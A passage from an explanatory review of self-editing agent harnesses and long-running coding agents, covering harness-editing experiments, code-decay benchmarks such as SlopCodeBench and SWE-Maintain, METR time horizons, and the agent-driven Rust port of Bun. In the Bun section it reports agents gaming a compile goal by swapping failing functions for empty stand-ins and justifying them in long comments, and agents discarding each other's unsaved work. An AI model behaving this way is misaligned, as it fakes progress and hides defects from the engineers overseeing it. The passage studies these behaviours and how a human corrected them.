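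Which figure matters depends on whether there is a way to recognise a right answer. In a new criminal case, nothing shows which of 64 predictions is correct, so a user would prefer the edited harness. A coding agent with good tests can find a single success among 64 attempts, and a self-editing system could then learn from it. For that purpose, solving new tasks is more useful than repeating old successes. The experiment is close to one that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed for studying the limit V*(W), but it compares a starting harness with an edited one, while theirs would compare four sets of tools.

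#### Hard tasks

In tasks that involve searching or using apps, an edit can change what information the model receives. One HotpotQA question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness used its second search to repeat the question and never found the page about the producer in 128 attempts. The edited harness searched for the name it had just found, reached the page in 125 of its attempts and answered correctly in 122. This is a clear case of expansion, with the model's weights unchanged.

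Such cases were uncommon among the hardest questions. Kim and colleagues edited harnesses for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA and for GPT-OSS-120B on AppWorld, keeping the best harness from each of two searches per benchmark. For comparison, they ran the starting harness with the larger Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA and with GPT-OSS-120B at higher reasoning effort on AppWorld. The task counts below are converted from the paper's percentages.

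| Hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts | Starting harness | Edited harnesses | Stronger alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (41 questions) | 29 | 29–30 | 32 |
| AppWorld (63 tasks) | 52 | 56–58 | 58 |

Across all HotpotQA questions, both edited harnesses beat the larger model at the first attempt. They never did so on the hard questions, where they solved at most one more question than the starting harness. A further search focused on hard questions raised pass@1 on these questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, but the number solved at least once stayed at 30. The AppWorld result is more encouraging. The edited harnesses solved four to six hard tasks that the starting harness did not, though asking the model to reason for longer did at least as well.

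These subsets are small, and the gap between 30 and 32 questions is not evidence of a fixed limit. Still, averaging over easy and hard tasks hides this pattern.

Kim and colleagues also tested the edited text-classification harness on three new datasets. At 64 attempts, it scored 6 to 11 points lower than the starting harness on all of them. The edited harness chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. For a dataset of banking questions, each with exactly one correct label, it chose a prompt that allows several labels, which suits criminal charges. The agent then gave two labels to a question from a customer who needed a new card and mentioned living in the United States, and the scoring program marked the answer wrong.

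### Restraining the edits

If edits overfit because the search can exploit every detail of its tasks, restraining the search should help. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) lets the editor change any part of the harness but limits how. A candidate can combine three or four changes in the early rounds but only one at the end, so that later gains or losses can be traced to a single change. Before any test, a second model reads the new code and rejects names, answers or rules that apply only to the benchmark. The system also keeps a record of failed ideas and proposes deleting parts that haven't brought a recent gain.

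To be accepted, a candidate must improve the score by more than chance variation, which the researchers first measured by running the unchanged harness repeatedly. On Terminal-Bench, with two attempts at each of the 89 tasks, the margin was three successes out of 178. A candidate may use up to 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each extra success. The system accepted a candidate that used 130% more tokens because it had seven extra successes. It rejected another that used only 26% more because its three extra successes were within the margin.

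Xia and colleagues ran one search each on command-line tasks, legal work and engineering design, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the policy model. They then tested each final harness, unchanged, on tasks that the search had never used. They also repeated every search from the beginning.

| Held-out tasks | Tasks used for editing | Starting harness | RRSI | RRSI, repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
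| Harvey LAB, separate tasks (legal work) | Harvey LAB | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| JobBench (professional work) | Harvey LAB | 36.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| GDPval (professional work) | Harvey LAB | 48.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| APEX-Agents (professional work) | Harvey LAB | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| Frontier-Eng (engineering) | EngDesign | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

Scores rose on all six held-out sets in both searches. The 95% confidence intervals all exclude zero, although some are oddly lopsided for the method used, such as 1.1 to 4.0 around the gain of 1.8 points on SWE-bench. The agreement between the two searches is more persuasive than the intervals. Language models graded the legal and professional work, but simulators graded the engineering designs, so the gains can't all come from writing in a way that language models like.

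The gain on SWE-bench is small, and it doesn't contradict the result from Wang and colleagues, who tested on only 34 held-out tasks and so could easily have missed a 2-point improvement.

Four other editing systems started from the same harness and had the same number of candidates. On the legal tasks used for editing, Meta-Harness raised the score from 89.4 to 93.0, while RRSI raised it to 90.5. On the three sets of professional work, RRSI averaged 43.6, compared with 40.6 for Meta-Harness and 39.7 for the starting harness. Two of the other systems averaged less than the starting harness.

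The final harnesses help explain this. Meta-Harness had added a 730-word working method that restated how the legal benchmark grades its answers. RRSI had kept only four edits after evaluating 32 candidates. One of these edits adds a check, useful in most office work, that rereads the finished document and reports problems such as a figure from the source files that the agent left out.

Removing all the restraints raised the score on the legal tasks to 92.8 and lowered the average on professional work to 40.3. This is good evidence that the restraints improved transfer, since nothing else in the search changed.

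RRSI's results address the objection about new tasks better than the one about equal budgets. On the legal tasks, its harness used 2.42 million tokens per attempt, 55% more than the starting harness's 1.56 million. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation accounts for part of the gain. A fair test would give the starting harness 55% more tokens too, perhaps by letting the agent make a second attempt at some tasks and choose between the results. On Terminal-Bench, parallel attempts without tests gained about 4 points for five times the computation. If professional work responds similarly, the gain from RRSI's harness still justifies its extra tokens.

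### Equal budgets in AIDE²

The design of AIDE² answers much of the objection about budgets. Srikanth and colleagues fixed the budget for each task, and the starting agent already uses it to make one attempt after another, so every rewrite had to beat repeated attempts with the same budget. Tests on benchmarks not used in the search answer the other objection.

The budget for each task doesn't include the eight-day search. Someone with a single program to optimise might do better to spend that money on more attempts with the starting agent. The search is worthwhile only if the final agent is then used on many tasks, and how many depends on the gain per task.

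Comparing agents on equal budgets also doesn't show whether the rewrites help them find new solutions or find the same ones more often. On the weather model, the final agent succeeded in all three runs and the starting agent in one at most. If the starting agent did succeed once, the best of its three runs would nearly have matched one run of the final agent, with three times the budget. The rewrites would then have made a rare success dependable, which is valuable, without extending what the language model could find.

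## Benchmarks in which agents keep extending their own code

An edit can work on new tasks at equal cost and still make the next edit harder. The retests don't measure this, and neither do benchmarks such as SWE-bench, in which an agent fixes one issue in a repository that people built. Those people already decided how to divide the program into files, where to check the input and which functions to share. The agent makes a small change within that structure, and the benchmark resets the repository before the next issue, so the agent never builds on its own work.

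*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly. ("Slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality language model output.) The 36 problems include a password manager, a backup scheduler and a program that grades spreadsheets. Each problem has three to eight versions, called checkpoints, for a total of 196.

At every checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the files it left at the previous checkpoint. It has no record of the earlier conversation, so it must infer the reasons for its old decisions from the code. The specification describes only what a user can observe, such as the commands the program accepts and the output it prints, so the agent chooses the functions, files and data structures. The agent sees a few examples but does not see the tests.

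### One program in five versions

One of the problems is a tool that searches source code:

1. The first version looks through Python files for an exact text or a regular expression (a pattern of characters) and prints the file, line and column of each match.
2. The second also searches JavaScript and C++, and a search rule can apply to only some of the languages.
3. The third searches by structure. In a pattern such as `print($X)`, the placeholder `$X` stands for any single piece of code, and if it occurs twice, both places must contain the same text.
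4. The fourth adds rules that select parts of the code's structure, and it can correct the code it finds.
5. The fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

An agent that scatters Python-specific code through the first version has to rewrite much of it for the second and again for the fifth, while an agent that starts with a separate component for each language can mostly add new components. The third version is a different kind of test, because a design built entirely around regular expressions can't handle it.

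By one agent's fifth version, most of the decisions had ended up in a single 117-line function. It had a branch for each kind of rule, then a loop that branched again based on where the match came from. Adding a new kind of rule would probably require changes in both places.

### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues measure this build-up with a score they call *structural erosion*. They start from a function's cyclomatic complexity, CC, which is roughly the number of decisions in it plus one. They combine this with its number of lines, SLOC, to give each function f a "mass":

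mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC > 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 30 and ten 16-line functions, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 300 and the small ones have a total mass of 160, so erosion is 300/460, or 65%. If the agent splits the large function into five, each with a complexity of about 7, erosion falls to zero.

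*Verbosity* is the share of lines that are duplicates of other code or that match a list of wasteful patterns:

verbosity = (flagged lines ∪ duplicated lines) / all lines

The symbol ∪ means that a line on both lists counts once. The paper's list has 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. Neither measure depends on whether the program works.

### How the programs changed

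The paper covers 15 models, each in a coding harness such as Codex or Claude Code. None of them completed any of the 36 problems with every test passing at every checkpoint. The benchmark reports three main scores:

- The *strict* score counts a checkpoint as solved if the program passes all its tests, including those from earlier checkpoints.
- The *isolated* score leaves out the earlier checkpoints' tests.
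- The *core* score requires only the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.

GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8%, and the best isolated score, 28.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best core score, 67.3%.

Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In a command-line tool written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The first version used a standard Python library to read its options. By the last version, the agent had replaced the library with its own code, which handled seven options with nearly identical pairs of branches and no shared helper function.

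These programs are probably much smaller than a million tokens, since agents wrote each one from scratch in at most eight sessions. If so, the agents could fit all of their own code in context, and the decline had other causes.

#### Compared with human repositories

Programs that people write also get worse over time, so the researchers applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories. The human repositories averaged 0.34 for erosion and 0.19 for verbosity, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' programs.

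The level of erosion differs greatly between agents' code and human code, but the evidence on the rate of decline is less clear. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human histories, while the figures for verbosity were closer, at 75.5% and 68%. Orlanski and colleagues also calculate that agents' code erodes five times as fast per step. But the two rates aren't really comparable, because a step is a whole set of new features for an agent and the interval between two sampled commits for a human project.

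The verbosity measure may also be biased against agents, because the researchers based their list partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. Duplication can also be deliberate, as in the widely used library Transformers, which has a verbosity of 0.45 mostly because its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models.

#### Asking for better code

A self-editing agent can rewrite its own prompt, so it matters whether a prompt can prevent this decline. Orlanski and colleagues tried one that tells the agent to avoid oversized functions, deep nesting, needless checks and similar faults. With GPT-5.5, it reduced average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The resulting code had less erosion than the average human repository and about the same verbosity.

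The prompt names many of the faults that the measures count, so some improvement was expected. It mainly improved the quality of the code at the start. Quality still fell between checkpoints at about the same rate, except with GPT-5.4, whose code got better. With the prompt, GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, or from 29 checkpoints to 18, although the average drop across the three models tested was only 2.4 points. A second prompt, which told the agent to plan before coding, produced smaller gains in quality and a slightly larger drop in the strict score.

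### The leaderboard in November 2026

The company Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, publishes newer results. On 21 November 2026, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* listed 34 runs, including these:

| Model and effort setting | Strict (%) | Isolated (%) | Core (%) | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3 | 31.6 | 69.4 | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
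| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8 | 29.1 | 66.3 | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3 | 32.1 | 70.9 | 0.66 | 0.38 | $3.84 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3 | 29.6 | 74.0 | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8 | 27.6 | 71.9 | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3 | 27.6 | 72.5 | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8 | 28.1 | 66.8 | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |

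GPT-6 Astra had the best strict score, but it solved only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 (32 versus 29), a difference that could be chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did no better with more effort, at four times the cost.

Verbosity has improved more clearly. Astra's verbosity of 0.16 is below the human average of 0.19, so agents that extend their own code don't always make it verbose. Astra's erosion is still well above the human average. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 aren't on this list and may do better.

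### How much the low scores show

A strict score of 16% makes performance look worse than it is, because one early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. In a problem with eight checkpoints, an uncorrected mistake at the second means failing seven of them. The isolated score leaves out the old tests, which roughly doubles the best result to 32%, but more than two thirds of checkpoints still fail at least one new test. Some of these failures may still come from earlier mistakes in code that the new features depend on.

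Hiding the tests also lowers the scores. Developers normally let an agent run a project's tests, but Orlanski and colleagues hide them because tests can reveal how the program should be organised. The agent then has to anticipate unusual inputs from the specification alone, and a well-designed program can fail because the agent overlooked one.

The core scores mostly avoid this issue, and they show that current models usually get the main features working. But the average core score across the models in the paper still fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. By the end of a problem, most programs lacked something the specification had explicitly asked for.

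It isn't clear that bad code caused this fall. Later specifications may simply be harder, as the third version of the search tool seems to be, and no agent in the experiment got a clean program to continue from. Erosion barely predicted whether the next checkpoint would pass (a correlation of −0.02). The number of lines predicted this somewhat better (−0.21), and it also better predicted the next checkpoint's cost. Larger programs seem harder to extend, but these correlations don't show that eroded programs are.

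### Chained milestones in real projects

In *SWE-Milestone*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same work with and without a clean starting point. They divided parts of the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 "milestones", each a group of commits with a common purpose. A milestone changes 27 files on average. Some milestones depend on others, and the agent receives each one after finishing its prerequisites.

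In the continuous setting, the agent's changes stay in the code from one milestone to the next, while in the independent setting every milestone starts from the developers' code. The projects begin with a human design in both settings, so this benchmark tests long-term maintenance more than architecture.

Orlanski and colleagues describe the result as pass rates falling from 80% to 38%, but these numbers are not pass rates. Deng and colleagues calculate a score from two quantities:

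recall = tests fixed / tests to fix

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An average milestone has 17 tests to fix and 6,218 that should keep passing. If an agent fixes 12 and breaks 20, recall is 0.71, precision is 13/33 or 0.39, and the score is 0.51. Precision is low even though the agent broke only 0.3% of the working tests, because it is calculated from the number of broken tests relative to the 12 fixed ones, not to all 6,218.

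By this measure, leading models scored over 80% on independent milestones, but the best score on continuous ones was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest share of milestones with every test passing, at 13.4%. In one extreme case, the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on independent milestones and 21.1% on continuous ones. Newer models have since superseded these.

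The agents kept adding new features at a nearly constant rate, but they got worse at keeping old ones working. Deng and colleagues traced broken tests through the runs of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that later failures increasingly came from earlier milestones. Some mistakes prevented later tests from running at all, so a single fault could count as many failures. Part of the drop to 38% therefore comes from counting the same faults repeatedly.

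The experiment also gives a rough idea of how much a large window helps. The three Gemini models had million-token windows in Google's own harness and scored 23 to 24%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36% in Claude Code, which compacted the model's history as it worked. The models differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison, but a large window didn't make up for the Gemini models' other weaknesses. Compaction did have a drawback, because Opus had to read more code after each one to regain context on the project. Within each harness, the models that read and searched the most also tended to score highest.

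### The same task from two histories

A drop in a continuous run can come from code that is hard to change or from old faults that nobody has repaired. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Maintain, a benchmark designed to separate the two causes. It contains 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents make the second and third changes twice, starting once from the developers' earlier work and once from their own, with the same task, model and hidden tests.

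Five coding systems, each run with two models (GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), produced 1,996 such pairs. Starting from their own code lowered the agents' success on the new task in all ten combinations, by an average of 5.6 points. When the tests from earlier changes also had to pass, the loss was 14 points. The table groups the pairs by the state of the agent's own code before the task.

| State of the agent's own code | Pairs | All tests pass, from developers' code (%) | All tests pass, from agent's code (%) | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
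|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,996 | 33.6 | 19.6 | −5.6 |
| Already fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7 | 1.9 | −7.6 |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3 | 56.6 | −1.4 |

In about two thirds of cases, the agents began with code that was already failing. They almost never fixed those failures, which is not surprising because nobody had told them about the failures and they couldn't see the tests. The old faults also made the new task harder. When the inherited code passed its tests, the agents did about as well starting from their own code as from the developers' code.

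In one example, an agent worked on a library that reads lists of changes to files. It had to add a function that accepts these lists as text, but its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. The next task was to accept text in a second place. The same agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied its earlier line-splitting method and failed again.

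Pan and colleagues conclude that the technical debt agents leave behind is mainly broken behaviour, not code that is hard to change. This fits the weak correlation between erosion and later success on SlopCodeBench. However, the median change in SWE-Maintain was only 17 lines, so after two changes most of the program is still human-written. The experiment therefore can't rule out that bad structure becomes a problem over dozens of changes, or in a program written entirely by an agent.

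A self-editing agent should keep a test for every ability its harness has gained and run all of them after each edit. Tests won't prevent every loss, since the agents on SWE-Milestone ran tests as they worked and still broke old features. The worst results there came from agents that edited the same files repeatedly and rarely ran tests.

### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known evidence that agents can do longer work comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gives models separate tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the success rates to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, known as the *50% time horizon*. On the current set of tasks, METR (2026) estimates that this horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

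METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It gives only a lower bound because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, based on METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, reports that the last logged update to METR's page was on 8 May.

A long horizon on separate tasks doesn't show that an agent can keep a program in good order. Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, took METR's tests as well as two of the benchmarks described above, both times in Claude Code:

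| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon | 4.9 hours | 12.0 hours |
| METR, 80% horizon | 49 minutes | 70 minutes |
| SWE-Milestone, score | 25.9% | 36.3% |
| SWE-Milestone, all tests pass | 6.3% | 11.6% |
| SlopCodeBench, core | 57.7% | 67.3% |
| SlopCodeBench, strict | 9.2% | 9.7% |

The 50% horizon more than doubled, although the estimates are rough (the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours). The newer model was better at most things, but its strict score on SlopCodeBench, which requires everything to keep working, rose by only one checkpoint.

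The 80% horizon helps to explain this. If Opus 4.6 completes 80% of tasks that take a person 70 minutes, and if its failures are independent and it never repairs them, it completes eight such tasks in a row only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Those eight tasks would take a person just over nine hours, less than the 12-hour task it completes half the time. An agent working on one long task can correct an early mistake before anyone grades the result, but in a series of tasks it submits each piece of work and builds the next on it, often without knowing that anything is wrong.

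## Large software projects and everyday use at companies

Compilers and tests report many mistakes soon after an agent makes them, so the agent can fix them before building on them. Agents depended on this feedback to build three very large programs in 2026.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into Rust. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes how agents wrote a compiler from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) discusses an experiment in which agents at the code editor company Cursor wrote a web browser. Sumner and Carlini work for Anthropic and used its models, and Cursor sells AI coding tools, so the sizes and costs below come from people with an interest in the results.

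| | Port of Bun | C compiler | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 780,000 lines | 100,000 lines | Over a million lines |
| Agents at once | About 64 at the peak | 16 | Hundreds |
| Cost | About $165,000 | About $20,000 | Trillions of tokens |
| Available for checking the result | The original program and its tests | Existing C programs, including Linux | Real web pages and public tests of web standards |

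### Translating Bun

Bun had 535,496 lines of code in the language Zig, not counting comments. In Zig, the programmer must release memory that the program no longer needs. If the programmer forgets, the program uses more and more memory, and releasing the same memory twice can crash it. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to translate it into Rust by hand, so his team would never have tried.

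He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express typical Zig code in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a guide of about 600 lines, according to the newsletter article *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Agents then recorded in a second file how long each field of every data structure in the program has to stay in memory. The Zig code was far too long for one context window, but these two files gave every agent the decisions that applied to the whole program, so each agent needed to open only the code it was working on.

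After a trial with three of the 1,448 Zig files, Sumner divided the rest among 64 agents. They worked in four separate copies of the project, 16 in each. For each piece of Rust, one agent wrote the code, two others reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed lines and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner kept the first agent's reasoning from them because he thinks an agent that has written code is biased towards accepting it.

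One reviewer found a bug in new code that had compiled and looked plausible. The code closed a connection to another program and immediately freed the connection's memory. The operating-system library finishes closing such a connection a moment later and then frees the memory itself, so it would have used memory that had already been freed and then freed it again.

When the agents finished the first draft, none of the program worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the harness sorted by component and assigned to the agents. According to Gergely, the agents worked through the errors from midnight until 11:30 a.m. while Sumner and his team slept.

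Bun's developers had written its tests in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests worked on the old program and the new one. The Linux tests numbered more than 60,000, with about 1.4 million individual checks. Two days after the first full run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor, and Sumner merged the code. He reports that nobody had skipped or deleted a test.

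The agents took in about 78 billion tokens, 72 billion of them from the cache, equivalent to reading the whole Zig program about 14,500 times. They wrote 690 million tokens, but the finished Rust code is only about 8 million tokens long. Nearly 99% of the output was therefore reasoning, reviews, commands and code that later changed.

### The engineer in charge

Sumner ran about 50 of these automated workflows and spent most of the 11 days monitoring them and reading their output. When something went wrong, he usually had Claude change the instructions that produced the code rather than fixing the code himself.

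The first problem appeared two minutes into the main run. Agents that shared a copy of the project were using commands that set aside or threw away all unsaved changes, including each other's. Sumner had Claude add a rule against these commands.

A later problem was closer to reward hacking. Sumner had asked for all the components to compile, and the agents did this by replacing functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

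In both cases, a model rewrote the instructions for its own later work, much like the self-editing systems in the experiments. But a person had noticed the problem and decided what to change. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions eventually, after the agents had built more code on top of them. Nobody ran the port without Sumner, so we don't know whether the agents would have finished it more slowly, at a higher cost or not at all.

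The four questions about human guidance also apply to his work. Sumner set the goal, dealt with runs that went wrong and made the final decision to merge. Bun's developers had written the tests over several years. The agents worked on their own mainly when writing, reviewing and repairing each piece of code, which was most of the labour but didn't include most of the important decisions.

### What the tests missed

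Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one assertion (a check that something is true while the program runs) in the Zig version also contained a call that registered a file for automatic reloading. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes from the released program, so the call was removed too. Automatic reloading worked in the developers' test builds but failed for some users.

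Another fault arose because an agent had set a limit to a temporary value, with a comment that the real one would come in a later phase, and the temporary value was never replaced. This lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects.

Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, argues that passing the tests isn't enough reason to trust a million lines of code that no person has reviewed. He leads the Zig project, which had fallen out with Bun, so he isn't a neutral critic, but his argument is strong. The same tests had failed to catch the memory bugs that made Sumner want to leave Zig, so there is little reason to expect them to catch the bugs in the new version.

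The 19 faults show that Kelley is right that passing the tests was not enough. However, the tests were better suited to the port than to finding old bugs, because they were mainly used to check that two versions of a program behave alike. Sumner relied mostly on Rust's compiler to catch memory bugs, but it can't fully check code marked "unsafe", which made up about 4% of the lines in July. Kelley's description of the code as unreviewed is only partly right. Two agents reviewed each change, and Sumner compared much of the Rust with the original himself, though no person could have read all of it carefully in 11 days.

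Kelley also objects that Sumner credits Rust with improvements that came from other work. Sumner's own figures partly support Kelley. The Linux version of Bun shrank from 88 to 70 megabytes, but only 6.8 of those 18 megabytes came from the translation, and the rest came from changes the team made afterwards. Sumner has better evidence on memory leaks. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory by the end and the new one 609. Sumner says his team had tried to fix the leaks in Zig but hadn't felt confident enough to merge the result.

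Other people have confirmed that the new version works. Prisma, a company that runs customers' applications, found that the old Bun could stop answering database queries after a pause because it still counted dead connections as live. Sumner quotes a Prisma engineer who says the Rust version handled the same failures perfectly. Willison (2026) searched the installed copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun.

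Claude Code runs on Bun, so Claude had rewritten part of the software that its own harness depends on. Of the three builds, this one comes closest to self-editing. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. The change gave the model no new way to work on code and no better instructions, so it is unlikely to improve the next rewrite.

### After the merge

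The port was ready to merge after 11 days, but the first stable release came more than three months later. Meanwhile, the team did 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool. It also set up a program that continuously feeds strange inputs to Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files). When the program finds a fault, Claude writes a fix and a person reviews it. By early July, the program had run the parsers 100 billion times, leading to about 15 fixes.

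Bun 1.4, the first stable release written in Rust, came out on 20 August 2026. Two weeks later, Sumner's release notes for the next version, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), listed 202 fixed issues. According to the notes, 15 of these issues affected things that had worked before 1.4.0. One made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less time out too early, and another made a program exit before its network connection was ready.

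These 15 problems can't simply be added to the 19 faults from the port, because Bun 1.4 also brought many new features and the notes don't trace the problems to their causes. The notes do show that the team can still change the program quickly. To help with this, the translation kept the structure of the Zig code so that people who knew the old version could find their way around the new one. The agents therefore inherited a human design, and the port is little evidence of how well they would have organised half a million lines themselves.

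### A compiler from scratch

Carlini's agents wrote a new program instead of translating an existing one. Over two weeks, they wrote a C compiler in Rust, according to Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026). A C compiler turns programs written in the language C into instructions for a processor. The 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, needed nearly 2,000 sessions, which averaged about $10 and 50 lines of finished code each.

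InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes how the agents worked at the same time on one shared code base and coordinated their changes themselves. The finished compiler could build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families. It could also build widely used databases such as SQLite and Postgres.

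Here the guidance came from existing programs. People have written C for half a century, so there is plenty of code with known behaviour. If a new compiler builds a database that returns wrong answers, the compiler has a bug, and developers can tell without reading the compiler's code. They can also build the same program with an established compiler and compare the results.

Carlini describes the work as going ahead without active human intervention, which seems fair for the period when the agents were running. But *Link* (2026), a set of notes on his post, points out that he first had to design the harness, tests and feedback for the agents. Other notes, published under the same title as *Building a C Compiler with a Team of Parallel Claudes*, add that the approach works only if the program that checks the agents' work is nearly perfect. If a faulty test accepts a bug, 16 agents will build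 on it with nobody there to catch the mistake. Carlini therefore had to anticipate problems, whereas Sumner corrected his agents as problems came up.

The compiler also had limitations that Carlini couldn't fix. For example, it can't produce the older 16-bit instructions for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Linux needs some of these instructions to start on an x86 machine, so the claim that the agents' compiler builds Linux isn't fully true for x86 machines.

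Tests like these can't show whether the code is well designed, so an expert's opinion is useful. Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM and the language Swift, reviewed the code, and *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that he was generally impressed. Lattner also argues that designing and maintaining software become more important as AI takes over writing it, and he expects translations and rewrites to become routine work for AI. But the compiler was an experiment, and a review of the finished code can't show what happens when people depend on it and ask for changes.

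### A browser from scratch

Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of a later Cursor post, reports that Cursor began with a single agent, which could not handle the job. Cursor then used multiple agents with different roles. Planners, with sub-planners under them, broke the project into tasks, and workers carried these out. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether the project was finished.

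Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, interviewed the engineer behind the browser, FastRender. Willison had already tried it, and Conffab's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) reprints his impressions. Google's home page looked mostly right, but the buttons had the wrong style, a huge plus icon appeared near one of them, and the name on the browser's tab was garbled. This is still remarkable for a program that agents wrote from scratch, and Willison had expected it to take until 2029. But the browser was far from ready for everyday use.

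Cursor's browser also took far more computing than Bun. If Cursor's figures of over a million lines and trillions of tokens both refer to the browser, the agents used roughly a million or more tokens per line, compared with about 100,000 for Bun. Sumner's tokens cost an average of $2.10 per million, and at that price a trillion would cost $2.1 million. Cursor's actual bill may have been quite different, because it depends on the models and the share of cached tokens.

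Willison had predicted that existing tests would make a browser much easier to build. Large public collections of tests, called conformance suites, check whether a browser follows web standards. They cover a great deal, but a page can still look wrong in ways that are obvious to a person and hard to write a test for. An agent that decides whether a browser is finished has to judge these problems itself. Sumner's much simpler rule was to continue until no test failed.

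### How tests replace instructions

A programmer's supervisor has to say what to do next, notice mistakes and decide when the work is good enough. In the port of Bun, software did much of this. The agents worked through a list of compiler errors, and later a list of failing tests. Each repair shortened the list, so the agents could tell that they were making progress, and they could stop when it was empty. This let them keep working through the night.

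The results fit the idea that better checks allow agents to work with less supervision. Bun had the most complete tests and produced the most dependable software, while the browser had the least precise target and produced visible faults. But three projects can't establish this, and Bun also had the closest supervision, a newer model, and a complete program for its agents to copy.

Gergely names three conditions for repeating Sumner's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens without knowing how well it will work. He thinks such projects go quickly only when the existing software is as well engineered as Bun. Kelley, who had read Bun's Zig code for years, considers it an example of how not to write Zig. If Kelley is right, the tests may matter more to such projects than the quality of the existing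 code.

An agent trying to improve its own harness has a harder task than Sumner's agents did. They had to make a program that behaved the same as the old one, so they could always get the right answer by running the old program. A better harness has to behave differently from the old one, so the agent can't use the old harness to tell which differences are improvements. It needs new tasks with reliable scores to judge them.

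All three builds show that such projects are feasible, but not how often similar attempts succeed, because people are more likely to write about a success. Sumner didn't expect the port to work at first and had planned to spend only a week trying. If it had failed, he might have deleted the code and gone back to fixing bugs, and few people outside the company would have heard about it.

### Everyday use

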